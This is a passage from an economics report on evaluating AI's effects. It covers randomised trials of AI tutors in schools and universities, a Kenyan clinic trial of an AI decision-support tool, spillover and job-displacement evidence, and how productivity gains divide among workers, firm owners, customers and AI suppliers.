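| High income | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Low income | 7.1% | 13.3% |
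| Gap | 4.9 points | 7.0 points |
| Young | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Old | 6.3% | 10.6% |
| Gap | 7.8 points | 13.5 points |

Both gaps widened in percentage points. But the income gap narrowed in relative terms, as high-income households went from 1.7 times to 1.5 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT. The age gap stayed at a little over two to one. Percentage points are better for counting how many households are missing out, and by that measure the poorer and older groups fell further behind in 2024.

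## Measuring benefits to pupils and patients

In a school or clinic, unlike at home, someone other than the pupil or patient usually decides whether to use AI, and the benefit to measure is learning or health. The pupil or patient may never touch the system. Patients may not know that their clinician checks diagnoses with AI, so it makes little sense to ask how much money they would accept to give it up. The evaluator instead has to find out whether their health improved.

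### Why researchers assign whole classes

If researchers gave an AI tutor to half the pupils in a class, the others could read their neighbours' screens, and the teacher would have to run two lessons at once. An AI alert about one patient may likewise change how a clinician treats the next. Researchers therefore usually assign whole classes, or all of a clinician's patients, to the same group.

Classmates share a teacher and tend to get similar results, so each extra pupil in a class adds less information than a pupil from a new class would:

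**Effective sample = number of pupils / (1 + (class size − 1) × *r*)**

Here *r* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. The AEA RCT Registry, a public register of experiments, has the plan for a trial in Sierra Leone with 81 classes of 30 pupils and an *r* of 0.15. Those 2,430 pupils give about as much precision as 2,430 / 5.35 = 454 pupils assigned individually. Ignoring the classes in the analysis would make the standard errors less than half their true size. Testing pupils beforehand recovers some of the lost precision.

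### Three trials with gains and one with a loss

The Sierra Leone trial went ahead with 48 classes. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes how maths teachers built half their lessons around Gemini, the company's AI model. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, using a mode that mostly replies with guiding questions.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied pupils in Tennessee who were behind in maths. In daily remedial sessions, they practised on the learning website Khan Academy and could click on its AI tutor, Khanmigo, for hints.

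In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors design their own AI tools, including practice tutors, simulations and role-play with imaginary clients.

| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | 19 universities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units assigned | 48 classes in 12 schools | 53 grades in 18 schools | 55 classes |
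| Length | 8 weeks | 2 school years | At least one term |
| Comparison group | Ordinary maths lessons | Remedial sessions, often with other software | Same kinds of course, without the instructor's AI tools |
| Use | 69% of pupils reached the requested 12 hours | 96% tried the tutor, but the median pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | Uneven, according to instructors |
| Average effect | +0.26 SD | +0.06 to +0.08 SD a year | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
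| Effect by pupil group | Larger for pupils who started stronger | No detectable differences | Not in the main results |

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised university trial, which Li and colleagues count among the major studies that found negative effects on learning.

The Sierra Leone estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49 SD. Google equates the eight-week gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The equivalent in years is large because the conversion implies that pupils in those countries normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 SD a year.

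Many of the teachers taught both Gemini classes and ordinary ones. Google argues that if they used any of the new methods in their ordinary lessons, the measured effect would be too small. However, if teachers spent extra time preparing Gemini lessons at the expense of their other classes, the measured effect would be too large.

In the university trial, the larger estimate comes from individual students' scores. Instructors had to remove the scores of students who refused to share their data, but only in AI classes. If weaker students refused more often, removing their scores would exaggerate the benefit. The 0.26 SD estimate avoids this problem because it uses averages for whole classes. Li and colleagues also excluded ten class-terms (a class-term is one class in one term) because students could have used AI in the exam. They had not planned to do this, but otherwise the results might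 have measured what students could do with AI rather than what they had learned.

### Estimates for pupils who used the tutor

Developers may prefer to quote the effect on pupils who used the tutor, which is larger than the average effect on everyone assigned to it. Khan Academy's founder chose the Tennessee trial's estimate of 0.14 SD for a full year of participation as "the number I want to anchor on" (Khan, *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). It is the second-year effect, 0.084 SD, divided by the share of assigned pupils who were still in remedial sessions, about 60%. Pupils left those sessions when they caught up, and the division assumes that they kept no benefit from their earlier practice. If they kept some, 0.14 SD is too high.

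The Sierra Leone trial has a similar estimate of 0.38 SD for completing 12 hours, which assumes that a pupil who completed 11 hours gained nothing. Google also estimates a gain of 0.016 SD per hour, which comes to only 0.19 SD over 12 hours. A head teacher planning 12 hours of lessons should expect a gain closer to the lower figure.

### Why the tutor trials disagree

One difference between the trials is whether pupils had to ask for help. In Sierra Leone the teacher wrote the opening prompts and the whole class used Gemini. In Tennessee pupils had to start the conversation, and the median pupil did so in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Many of the others were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies such as "idk".

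Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting pupils to engage with the tutor. The gains per hour were about what earlier research on Khan Academy without AI would predict, so practice alone could explain them. When Khan Academy made the tutor open by default in January 2026, pupils did not message it noticeably more. Even if pupils use a program more, their scores may not rise. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading program in which human helpers raised use by one to four minutes a week, but, as Oreopoulos and Low note, achievement did not rise.

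The comparison groups also differed. In 14 of the 18 Tennessee schools, at least some comparison sessions used other practice software, so the trial measured the gain from replacing one kind of software with another. In Sierra Leone, which has few qualified teachers, the comparison group had ordinary lessons. The Gemini lessons also introduced tablets or computers, work in pairs and a new lesson plan, any of which could have helped. To isolate the AI's effect, researchers would have to give some classes everything except Gemini.

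Another possible cause is that pupils let the AI do their thinking. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this at a high school in Turkey. According to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*, nearly a thousand pupils practised maths in 2023–24 with no AI, with a version of GPT-4 that would give answers, or with one that gave only hints. The pupils who could get answers did 48% better than the no-AI group in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Those given only hints did about as well in the exam as the no-AI group, so the restrictions prevented the harm but produced no lasting gain.

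Guidance for students can also help. In an experiment in Chile, researchers first sent university students emails encouraging them to use a chatbot, which raised reported use by 11 percentage points but did not improve midterm results. Before the final exam, another set of emails explained how to use the chatbot as a tutor, for example by asking for practice questions and step-by-step explanations. J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning* reports that this guidance raised final exam results by 0.22 standard deviations.

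Unrestricted access to AI doesn't always harm learning. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found in an experiment with 334 university students that an AI tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 SD, and that unrestricted access worked better than making students read by themselves first. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates who used ordinary AI tools to study an unfamiliar topic scored 0.27 SD higher than other students on a test without AI, and the gain was still there a week later.

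These trials can't show whether their results differed because university students are better than schoolchildren at using AI to learn, since the tasks differed too. The Turkish pupils were practising maths problems, while Contractor and Reyes' undergraduates were learning about a new topic and writing an essay on it.

Li and colleagues attribute their positive result to instructors' knowledge of their own students, and contrast it with trials that imposed one tool on everyone. This would explain why their result differs from that of Liu, Sweet and colleagues, and it fits the findings from Sierra Leone, where teachers designed their own lessons. But Li and colleagues compared instructor-designed tools only with having no special AI tool, not with a standard one. A university could test the explanation by giving some classes a standard tutor and others a version their instructor had adapted.

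### Which pupils gained most

In Sierra Leone, stronger pupils gained more. Google's estimates can be written as

**Effect = 0.250 + 0.195 × starting maths score**

where the starting score is in SDs and zero is roughly average. A pupil who started one SD above zero gained about 0.45 SD, and a pupil who started one SD below gained about 0.06 SD. Gemini lessons therefore widened the gap between these two pupils by 0.39 SD.

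School grade made an even larger difference. The estimated effect was −0.08 SD in grade 7 and +0.35 SD in grade 8. Both grades took the same tests, so grade 8 pupils probably had higher starting scores. Stronger pupils may therefore have seemed to benefit more partly because more of them were in grade 8. Comparing stronger and weaker pupils within each grade would show how much of the difference was due to grade. The grade 7 estimate comes from only 16 classes, so it is weak evidence that Gemini harmed younger pupils.

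The Tennessee trial found no significant differences between groups of pupils, but it was only precise enough to rule out large ones. Almost all of its pupils were behind in maths when they joined, so it also couldn't show how the strongest pupils in a school would have done. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that students in the middle of the range gained most.

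Dang and Nguyen found the reverse pattern in their study of AI-generated revision materials in a UK economics course, where most of the gain came from the lowest marks. They argue that weaker students benefit most when a human tutor checks the material first, because these students are the least able to tell good AI output from bad, a problem they call the judgement burden. Producing and checking five weeks of material took about two and a half hours.

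The explanation is plausible and also fits the results for Kenyan business owners. But the course gave students extra material as well as checked material, and extra material could have helped weaker students even if nobody had checked it. Marks barely rose in the half of the course with the new materials. Most of the estimated gain comes from a 1.6-mark fall in the other half, possibly because students moved revision time away from it. Giving some students checked materials and others the unchecked versions would test the explanation.

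Teachers could also vary their help. Gurung, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite preliminary evidence that weaker pupils gain more than stronger ones when human tutors work alongside AI. They studied a policy for 635 pupils in which tutors approached those below their grade's median and waited for the others to ask for help.

### Patients in Kenyan clinics

Health researchers have often measured how well AI or clinicians answer test cases, but far fewer have measured what happens to patients. In 2026 the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* described a trial in Kenya as one of the first randomised trials worldwide to test how generative AI affects patients' outcomes.

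The trial took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officer's typed notes and raised a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda clinics, officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to doctors who reviewed the visits.

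*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then tested whether patients did better. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed about 9,300 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, as judged by experts.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
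| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08), not significant |
| Death or hospital admission | 0.3% | 0.4% | Odds ratio 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94), not significant |
| Appropriate diagnosis in notes | | | Odds ratio 1.74, significant |
| Appropriate treatment plan in notes | | | Odds ratio 1.71, significant |
| Median visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | |

An odds ratio below 1 means the event was less likely with AI. Treatment failure was slightly more common with AI in the raw figures but less common after adjustment, probably because the two groups of officers worked in different clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the comparison group's.

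This can reverse a result. Suppose AI cuts failures from 40 to 30 per 1,000 patients at a clinic with very sick patients, and from 10 to 8 at another. If officers with AI see 80% of their patients at the first clinic, and officers without it see 80% of theirs at the second, the overall rates are 25.6 failures per 1,000 with AI and 16 without. AI would appear harmful even though it reduced failures at both clinics.

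The adjusted estimate is equivalent to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, but the plausible range runs from 13 fewer to one more, so the data are also compatible with no benefit. The AI itself cost about $0.04 per patient. If the estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8, excluding the cost of running the software and training staff.

Better decisions could do little to reduce treatment failure, because 98% of patients in the comparison group avoided it anyway. Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. One of Penda's clinical officers told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. Catching such a defect may matter for the rest of the child's life, even if missing it would not have counted as a treatment failure within 14 days. But this is one case, and her belief that she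 would have missed the defect is a guess. Earlier detection of high blood pressure or diabetes risk might also bring benefits over years, but the trial found no improvement in diagnosing high blood pressure, and officers with AI identified slightly fewer patients as at risk of diabetes.

Clinicians also did not always follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The trial therefore measured the benefit of giving officers the tool, and patients might gain more if officers followed good advice more often.

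Agweyu and colleagues found no evidence that the effect varied by patients' age or sex. But there were only 196 treatment failures, too few to detect anything except a very large difference, and only 136 patients were over 55, so the results can't show whether older patients would gain less.

### Clinicians' time and patients' health

A tool can save clinicians time without improving anyone's health. If an AI scribe saves a doctor two minutes of note-taking on each of 30 daily visits, the doctor gains an hour a day. Patients benefit only if the doctor uses that hour to talk to them for longer or to see people who would otherwise have waited. If the doctor goes home earlier instead, the benefit goes to the doctor.

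A tool can also improve care without saving time. At Penda, notes and treatment plans got better with AI Consult, while visits took about as long as before and patients were equally satisfied. Evaluators should therefore report clinicians' hours, the number of patients seen and patients' health separately. Measuring only the time saved would have missed the improvement in care, and counting only the errors avoided would have suggested a health gain that the trial could not confirm.

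### When quality depends on language

An AI system may understand one language or dialect better than another, but the group that gets worse answers doesn't always benefit less. Suppose a health chatbot gives correct advice to 90% of people who ask in standard English and 75% of those who ask in a local dialect.

| Patients | Correct advice with the chatbot | Correct advice without it | Benefit, in percentage points |
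| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard English speakers | 90% | 70% | +20 |
| Dialect speakers with a nurse nearby | 75% | 80% | −5 |
| Dialect speakers without a nurse nearby | 75% | 40% | +35 |

Dialect speakers who have no nurse gain the most from the chatbot, even though it gives them worse answers. Dialect speakers who do have a nurse are worse off if they use the chatbot instead. Testing the chatbot in each language would reveal the 15-point gap in answer quality, but not which patients were better off.

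In the Sierra Leone trial, researchers tested pupils' English reading before the lessons began, then checked whether weaker readers gained less from Gemini. For each additional SD in reading, the estimated effect of the lessons changed by −0.03 SD (95% confidence interval about −0.15 to +0.09). Pupils who had not reached even the lowest reading level seemed to gain almost as much as the others, but this estimate was much less certain.

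This is encouraging, since pupils communicated with Gemini in writing, but working in pairs may have hidden a disadvantage. A pupil who couldn't read the answer could rely on a partner and a teacher, but would have neither when using Gemini alone at home. Teachers in focus groups still named literacy gaps as a problem in their classrooms. The trial also measured how well pupils read English but didn't test how well Gemini works in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language. To test that, researchers could randomly assign classes to use Gemini in English or Krio, have fluent speakers check Gemini's answers, and give all the pupils the same maths test.

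## Measuring effects on people who do not use the system

A trial that compares people who have an AI system with people who don't is reliable only if other people's use of the system doesn't affect those without it. But a job applicant can lose out to rivals who polish their applications with a chatbot, and a call-centre worker can lose a job because a client abroad installed one. These effects are called spillovers, and they are the part of the formula for benefit per head that researchers most often leave out.

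### How an ordinary trial counts a loss twice

Suppose a town has 200 job seekers, and 30 in every 100 would find work this year without AI. A trial gives an AI application assistant to 100 of them, chosen at random, and 36 of those find work. The trial's result depends on how many of the other 100 find work.

| Situation in the town | Non-users who find work, per 100 | Trial's estimate (users minus non-users) | True effect on users | Spillover on non-users | Extra people in work |
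| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The number of jobs is fixed | 24 | +12 | +6 | −6 | 0 |
| Non-users are unaffected | 30 | +6 | +6 | 0 | +6 |
| Users share tips, and employers have room for more staff | 33 | +3 | +6 | +3 | +9 |

If the number of jobs is fixed, six jobs move from non-users to users. The trial counts these jobs twice, as the users' gain (36 instead of 30) and as the comparison group's loss (24 instead of 30), so it shows a benefit of 12 points when the town has gained nothing. If users share what they learn, the assistant does the most good, but its estimated benefit is lowest. A larger trial would not correct these errors.

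### Varying the share of users from place to place

Researchers can measure spillover, the effect on people who do not use the system, by randomising at two levels. They first randomly set the share of people in each place who will be offered the system, with some places getting none. They then choose the individuals in each place by lottery. Comparing people without the system across places shows the spillover, and comparing users with people in places that have no system shows the true effect on users.

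Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test a French job-search programme. Private agencies gave intensive help to young graduates who had been looking for work for at least six months. Each client was supposed to meet a caseworker every week, and part of the agency's fee depended on the client finding a job and keeping it. The researchers randomly assigned 235 local areas to offer the programme to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose who would receive the offer within each area.

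The main results cover 11,806 people who were out of work at the start and answered a survey eight months later.

| Comparison | Difference in the share with a long-term job |
| --- | --- |
| People offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.5 points |
| People not offered help in those areas, compared with people in areas without the programme | −2.1 points |
| People offered help, compared with people in areas without the programme | +0.4 points (not significant) |

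J-PAL points out in its summary of the trial that researchers who compared people only within areas would have concluded that the help worked in the short run. But most of the apparent gain arose because neighbours who did not get the help did worse. The estimate of −2.1 points is uncertain, since it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%.

Only 43% of these job seekers took up the offer. Crépon and colleagues estimate that the help made them 3.6 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in areas without the programme. If the other 57% had the same 2.1-point loss as people who never got an offer, the average effect of an offer is (0.43 × 3.6) − (0.57 × 2.1), or about 0.4 points, as in the table. The programme could therefore help the people who used it and still have almost no average effect on the job seekers who were offered it.

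Overall, the estimated effect was a net loss of 12 long-term jobs for every 1,000 people who received help. The programme led 36 of them to find long-term jobs, but the same areas had about 2,300 eligible people who received no help, and 48 of those people missed out on jobs as a result. An ordinary trial would have shown a gain of 57 jobs. Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the net loss literally, because the margin of error includes zero. The gains had also disappeared by the 12-month survey, so the programme seems to have helped some people find work sooner while others took longer.

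Displacement was much larger, at 7.7 points, in areas of high unemployment during the recession that began in 2008, and was not significant elsewhere. An AI system tested while employers are short of staff might therefore look harmless but displace people in the next recession.

### What the same design would need for an AI system

Each place in the trial has to contain most of the competition between users and non-users. Towns would work for an AI assistant that helps people apply for jobs in shops and restaurants, but not for one that helps with remote programming jobs, because users in one town would compete with applicants everywhere. Applicants in towns without the assistant would then be displaced too, and comparing towns would miss this.

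Some places must also have almost no users, which is no longer possible for chatbots in general because anyone with an internet connection in most countries can try one for free. Researchers can still test a system that few people have yet, such as a new assistant for a public employment service, or vary how much training and encouragement people get. Either trial would measure the effect of adding the new system or the extra support to the free chatbots, not the effect of AI as a whole.

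The share of users among competitors has to vary a lot between areas. The French trial's main weakness was that this share varied too little. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers on average, so moving from an area that offered help to 25% of eligible graduates to one that offered it to 75% raised the share of young job seekers with an offer by just 0.19 × 50 = 9.5 points. Crépon and colleagues could not show that displacement grew with the share treated, and they had no data on displacement among the other 81%. A trial of an AI assistant should offer it to most of the people who compete for the same jobs, and follow a sample of competitors who aren't eligible.

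The evaluator also needs a list of non-users, drawn up before the lottery. The supplier's logs don't include them, so the list has to come from a source such as a register of job seekers, patients or firms. Adding places improves the trial more than adding people in each place, just as adding classes improves a school trial more than adding pupils to each class. The trial also has to last long enough for employers to react. Displacement may shrink if employers open more vacancies when applicants improve, or grow if they find that AI can do the job.

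### Jobs that employers do not offer

An employer may use AI for work that a new recruit would otherwise have done. Lichtinger points out that a trial of an AI tool among employees can't detect a role that the firm decides not to open. The person who would have got the job can't report the loss either, because the job was never advertised. Researchers have to look for the missing jobs in employment records.

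Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, did this with records from the US payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by exposure, an estimate of how far a language model could take over an occupation's tasks. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. If exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022, but they had 89:

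**Shortfall = 1 − 89/110 = 19%**

The same measure was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth still grew by about 4%. Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The falls were largest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. Occupations where people mostly use it to assist their own work did not follow the same pattern.

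A comparison between occupations can count a person twice, as an ordinary trial does, so the 19% is not the share of young people who lost work to AI. If two occupations would each have employed 100 young people, but five would-be programmers become electricians instead, one occupation employs 95 and the other 105. The shortfall is 1 − 95/105, or about 10%, though nobody is out of work. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the fall in exposed ones. Total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 2%, while employment in every older age group grew.

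In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined a US government survey for June to August 2026. They found no significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees, even when they included people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed. This is compatible with the payroll results if graduates who can't get jobs exposed to AI take other jobs.

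Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked whether the firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer young people, which the payroll data can't show. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records of jobs and pay. Early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not changed their hiring of early-career workers any more than other workplaces had.

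That is evidence against AI as the cause, but it is less decisive than it seems. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents were common. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't also means comparing users with non-users again. Suppose each group of firms would have hired 100 juniors without AI. The adopters hire 90 because AI does some of the work, and they win so much business from the non-adopters that those firms also hire only 90. The comparison shows no difference, even though the two groups together hired 20 fewer juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this kind of problem, and also note that firms may change their hiring in anticipation of AI and that it is difficult to measure which firms have adopted it.

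Lichtinger reports the opposite result from his research with Hosseini on US firms, where junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not. The results may differ because Lichtinger and Hosseini identified adopters from job advertisements asking for AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that these advertisements reliably show who uses chatbots.

*AI and employment in Australia* (2026), by Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), found a weaker pattern. Between November 2022 and February 2026, employment grew by 5.6% in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 9.5% in the least exposed fifth. Employment grew slightly faster among people aged 20 to 24 than among older people. DEWR estimates that an occupation one standard deviation more exposed than average had about 2% fewer workers than its earlier trend implied. But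 this estimate was no longer significant when DEWR used either of two other measures of exposure, or left the Covid period out of the earlier trend. Many of the most exposed occupations, such as filing clerks, were also declining long before ChatGPT.

### Why exposed occupations might have declined anyway

Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations is a form of difference-in-differences. It assumes that without AI, employment would have grown equally in both. But highly exposed jobs are mostly office jobs, many of them for graduates, and several other shocks hit those jobs at about the same time as AI.

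Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested some of these explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. Without adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth.

| Other explanation | Why it could affect the same jobs | Result of the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interest rates | They began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release | Gap of 17.8 points after adjustment |
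| Over-hiring in the pandemic | Technology firms may have recruited too many people and then cut back | Gap about the same without computer occupations, slightly smaller without technology firms |
| Remote work | New recruits may be harder to train and supervise at a distance | Gap of 15.2 points after adjustment |
| Education | The pandemic may have left new graduates less well prepared | Gap of 9.1 points after adjustment |

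The check on interest rates is weaker than it looks. It uses pre-2020 estimates of how rate rises affect each occupation, and these mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss the effect on office jobs. Timing is better evidence, because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

Researchers still dispute how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and employment. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as the payroll data allowed and still found a link, so the difference in results may come from the data.

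The adjustment for education is the hardest to interpret. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, its effect should appear in graduate jobs, and adjusting for education removes part of that effect. If the pandemic damaged students' learning, the adjustment is right. In a second sample of firms, it cut the gap from 19.3 points to 5.9, and the remaining gap was not significant. The data don't show which explanation is correct, so AI could have caused nearly all of the gap or almost none of it.

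The exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in them rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations between 2018–19 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic boom, but the other 17 took the exposed occupations below their 2018–19 position relative to the least exposed ones, so a return to normal can't be the whole explanation.

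The size of the gap may also be specific to ADP's clients, which tend to be large firms. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate's 95% confidence interval includes zero. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, trace much of the difference between the two sources to education, health care and public administration. They present their results as descriptive, not as estimates of AI's effect.

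The fall in hiring of young people in US jobs exposed to AI is reasonably well documented, but its size is uncertain, and AI is only one plausible cause. A government that subsidises AI tools for small firms could produce stronger evidence by randomly varying the share of subsidised firms across regions and counting junior hires at all firms, including those without the subsidy.

### Work lost in other countries

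When an American company installs a chatbot, a contractor's staff on another continent may lose work. An evaluation of only the company's employees and customers would leave them out. Leigh (2026) warns in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital* that cheap machine expertise threatens countries that export services, such as India and the Philippines.

In the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, call-centre support agents, most of whom worked in the Philippines, solved 15% more problems an hour with an AI assistant. If the number of problems stays the same, the company needs 1/1.15 = 87% as many hours of work, or 13% fewer. The trial would show a gain per agent even if one agent in eight later lost their job.

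A country's employment figures can't show how many jobs have been lost to AI. Suppose a country's call centres employ 100,000 people and would have come to employ 120,000 without AI. If they grow to 110,000 instead, the figures will show a gain of 10,000 jobs, even though there are 10,000 fewer than there would have been without AI.

Call centre employment can also rise in one country while falling overall, for example if companies close call centres in rich countries and move the remaining work abroad. An overall fall wouldn't prove that AI caused it either, since clients may have cut back for other reasons.

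A better test would compare contractors' sites whose main clients had adopted chatbots with similar sites whose main clients hadn't. It would follow the pay of everyone who worked at both groups of sites at the start, including those who later left.

### Shared websites

Some websites depend on their users' contributions. When a programmer posts a question on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, thousands of others can later find the answer. If the programmer asks a chatbot instead, the answer stays private. The programmer may be better off, but the next person to search the site finds nothing, and people who don't use AI have no substitute for the missing answer.

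In the review accompanying their browsing study, Blank and colleagues describe several signs that this is happening. Two research teams found that activity on Stack Overflow declined after ChatGPT's release, which they attributed to programmers asking the chatbot instead. Lyu and colleagues found that views fell more for Wikipedia articles that resembled a chatbot's output. Padilla and colleagues found that people who adopted language models searched for information less often but for particular websites as often as before. These people also saw fewer online advertisements, which pay for many free sites.

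A fall in Wikipedia views isn't necessarily a loss to anybody, because readers may get the same facts from a chatbot that learned them from Wikipedia. Non-users lose if fewer people write and correct articles, so an evaluator should count active editors, unanswered questions and out-of-date pages as well as visits. On a question-and-answer site, a decline in easy questions matters less than a decline in hard ones, because the site may already have answers to the easy ones.

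A town-by-town trial couldn't measure these effects because everyone shares the same website. Lyu and colleagues instead compared Wikipedia articles that a chatbot could replace to those it couldn't. This is a reasonable alternative because articles on the same site are exposed to many of the same shocks, such as a change in how search engines rank Wikipedia. But a decline in editing could spread to both kinds of article, and the comparison would then underestimate the damage.

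### Gains to non-users

Spillovers can also be beneficial. A customer may get through sooner because an AI assistant helps the support staff, and a family may leave home before a flood because forecasters used a better model. These gains are harder to notice than losses, partly because they are often small for each person. If an assistant saves 240,000 customers five minutes each a year, it saves 20,000 hours in total, but hardly anyone will remember the five minutes, whereas ten people will know exactly what they have lost if the company also cuts their jobs.

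Small gains are also difficult to detect statistically. If customers' yearly waiting times have a standard deviation of 100 minutes, a saving of five minutes is 0.05 SD, and a trial would need about 12,500 customers for an 80% chance of detecting it. People rarely know that AI was involved, so a survey can't simply ask them. Some gains consist of something not happening, such as an evacuation that a more accurate storm forecast made unnecessary, and a person who stays at home as a result has no reason to think about the forecast.

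When each non-user depends on a known user, an evaluator can randomise the users and measure the effects on the non-users. The Kenyan trial of AI Consult randomised clinical officers and followed their patients, who did not use the tool. Ni and colleagues similarly used customers' ratings to evaluate Alibaba's assistant.

These trials can still understate the benefit when gains reach the comparison group. If agents with an assistant finish sooner and take more of the waiting calls, customers of the other agents also wait less, which shrinks the difference between the two groups of customers. To measure the full gain, a company with many call centres could give the assistant to none of the agents in some centres, half in others and all in the rest, then compare waiting times for all customers between the centres.

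Some effects on non-users are hard to classify as gains or losses. Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots had created new tasks for some Danish workers who had never used one. Across the workplaces they surveyed, such tasks included checking AI output and writing rules for AI use. An employee who corrects a colleague's AI-written reports may have gained a more responsible job or just more work, and an evaluator would have to ask which.

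## Tracing the gain to workers, owners and customers

An AI system can make people richer or poorer by changing wages, prices or profits, whether or not they use it. Economists use the term "incidence" for who ultimately receives a gain or bears a cost. The term comes from the study of taxes, where, for example, tenants may end up paying part of a tax on landlords through higher rents. Similarly, if AI saves a translator an hour of work, the gain may go to the customer through a lower price or to the agency's owner through a higher dividend.

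### Following £100 through one firm

Suppose a translation agency charges £500 for a technical manual. The job takes 20 hours at £20 an hour, so translators receive £400 and the owner keeps £100. With an AI system the same job takes 15 hours, which saves five hours of work, worth £100.

| What happens to the £100 | Customer pays | Translators receive | AI supplier receives | Owner keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
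| Before AI | £500 | £400 | £0 | £100 |
| Profit rises | £500 | £300 | £0 | £200 |
| Hourly pay rises | £500 | £400 | £0 | £100 |
| The price falls | £400 | £300 | £0 | £100 |
| The supplier ends its free trial and charges £100 | £500 | £300 | £100 | £100 |
| A mixture | £460 | £315 | £25 | £120 |

If translators receive the whole saving, their hourly pay rises by a third, to £26.67. If pay stays at £20 an hour, they work five fewer hours on each manual and earn £100 less for it. They lose no income if they can sell those hours elsewhere at the same rate, or if the lower price brings in a third more orders, because the agency then needs as many hours as before. If neither happens, the £100 gained by the owner, customer or supplier comes out of the translators' income, and the only net gain is free time that the translators didn't choose.

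### What decides the split

If only one agency has the AI system, it can keep charging £500. Once its rivals have the same system, one of them can offer the manual for £450, and the others have to match that price or lose the customer.

The AI supplier's share of the gain also depends on competition. A sole supplier could charge almost £100 per manual, because the agency would still be slightly better off paying than going without. If several suppliers offer equally good systems, the fee should fall towards the cost of running the model.

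| | Several AI suppliers | One AI supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Many competing agencies** | Customers get most of the £100 | The supplier gets most |
| **One agency** | The agency's owner gets most | The owner and the supplier bargain over it |

A translator who would be just as fast with AI at another agency gets a share of the gain, because her employer has to match what that agency would pay her. If her speed depends on software trained on her employer's past translations, she can't take the gain with her, and the employer has less reason to raise her pay. Her bargaining position also weakens if AI makes the work easy enough for many more people to do.

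### Measuring each share

The four shares have to add up to the saving:

**Value of work saved = extra pay + price cut + extra profit + AI fee**

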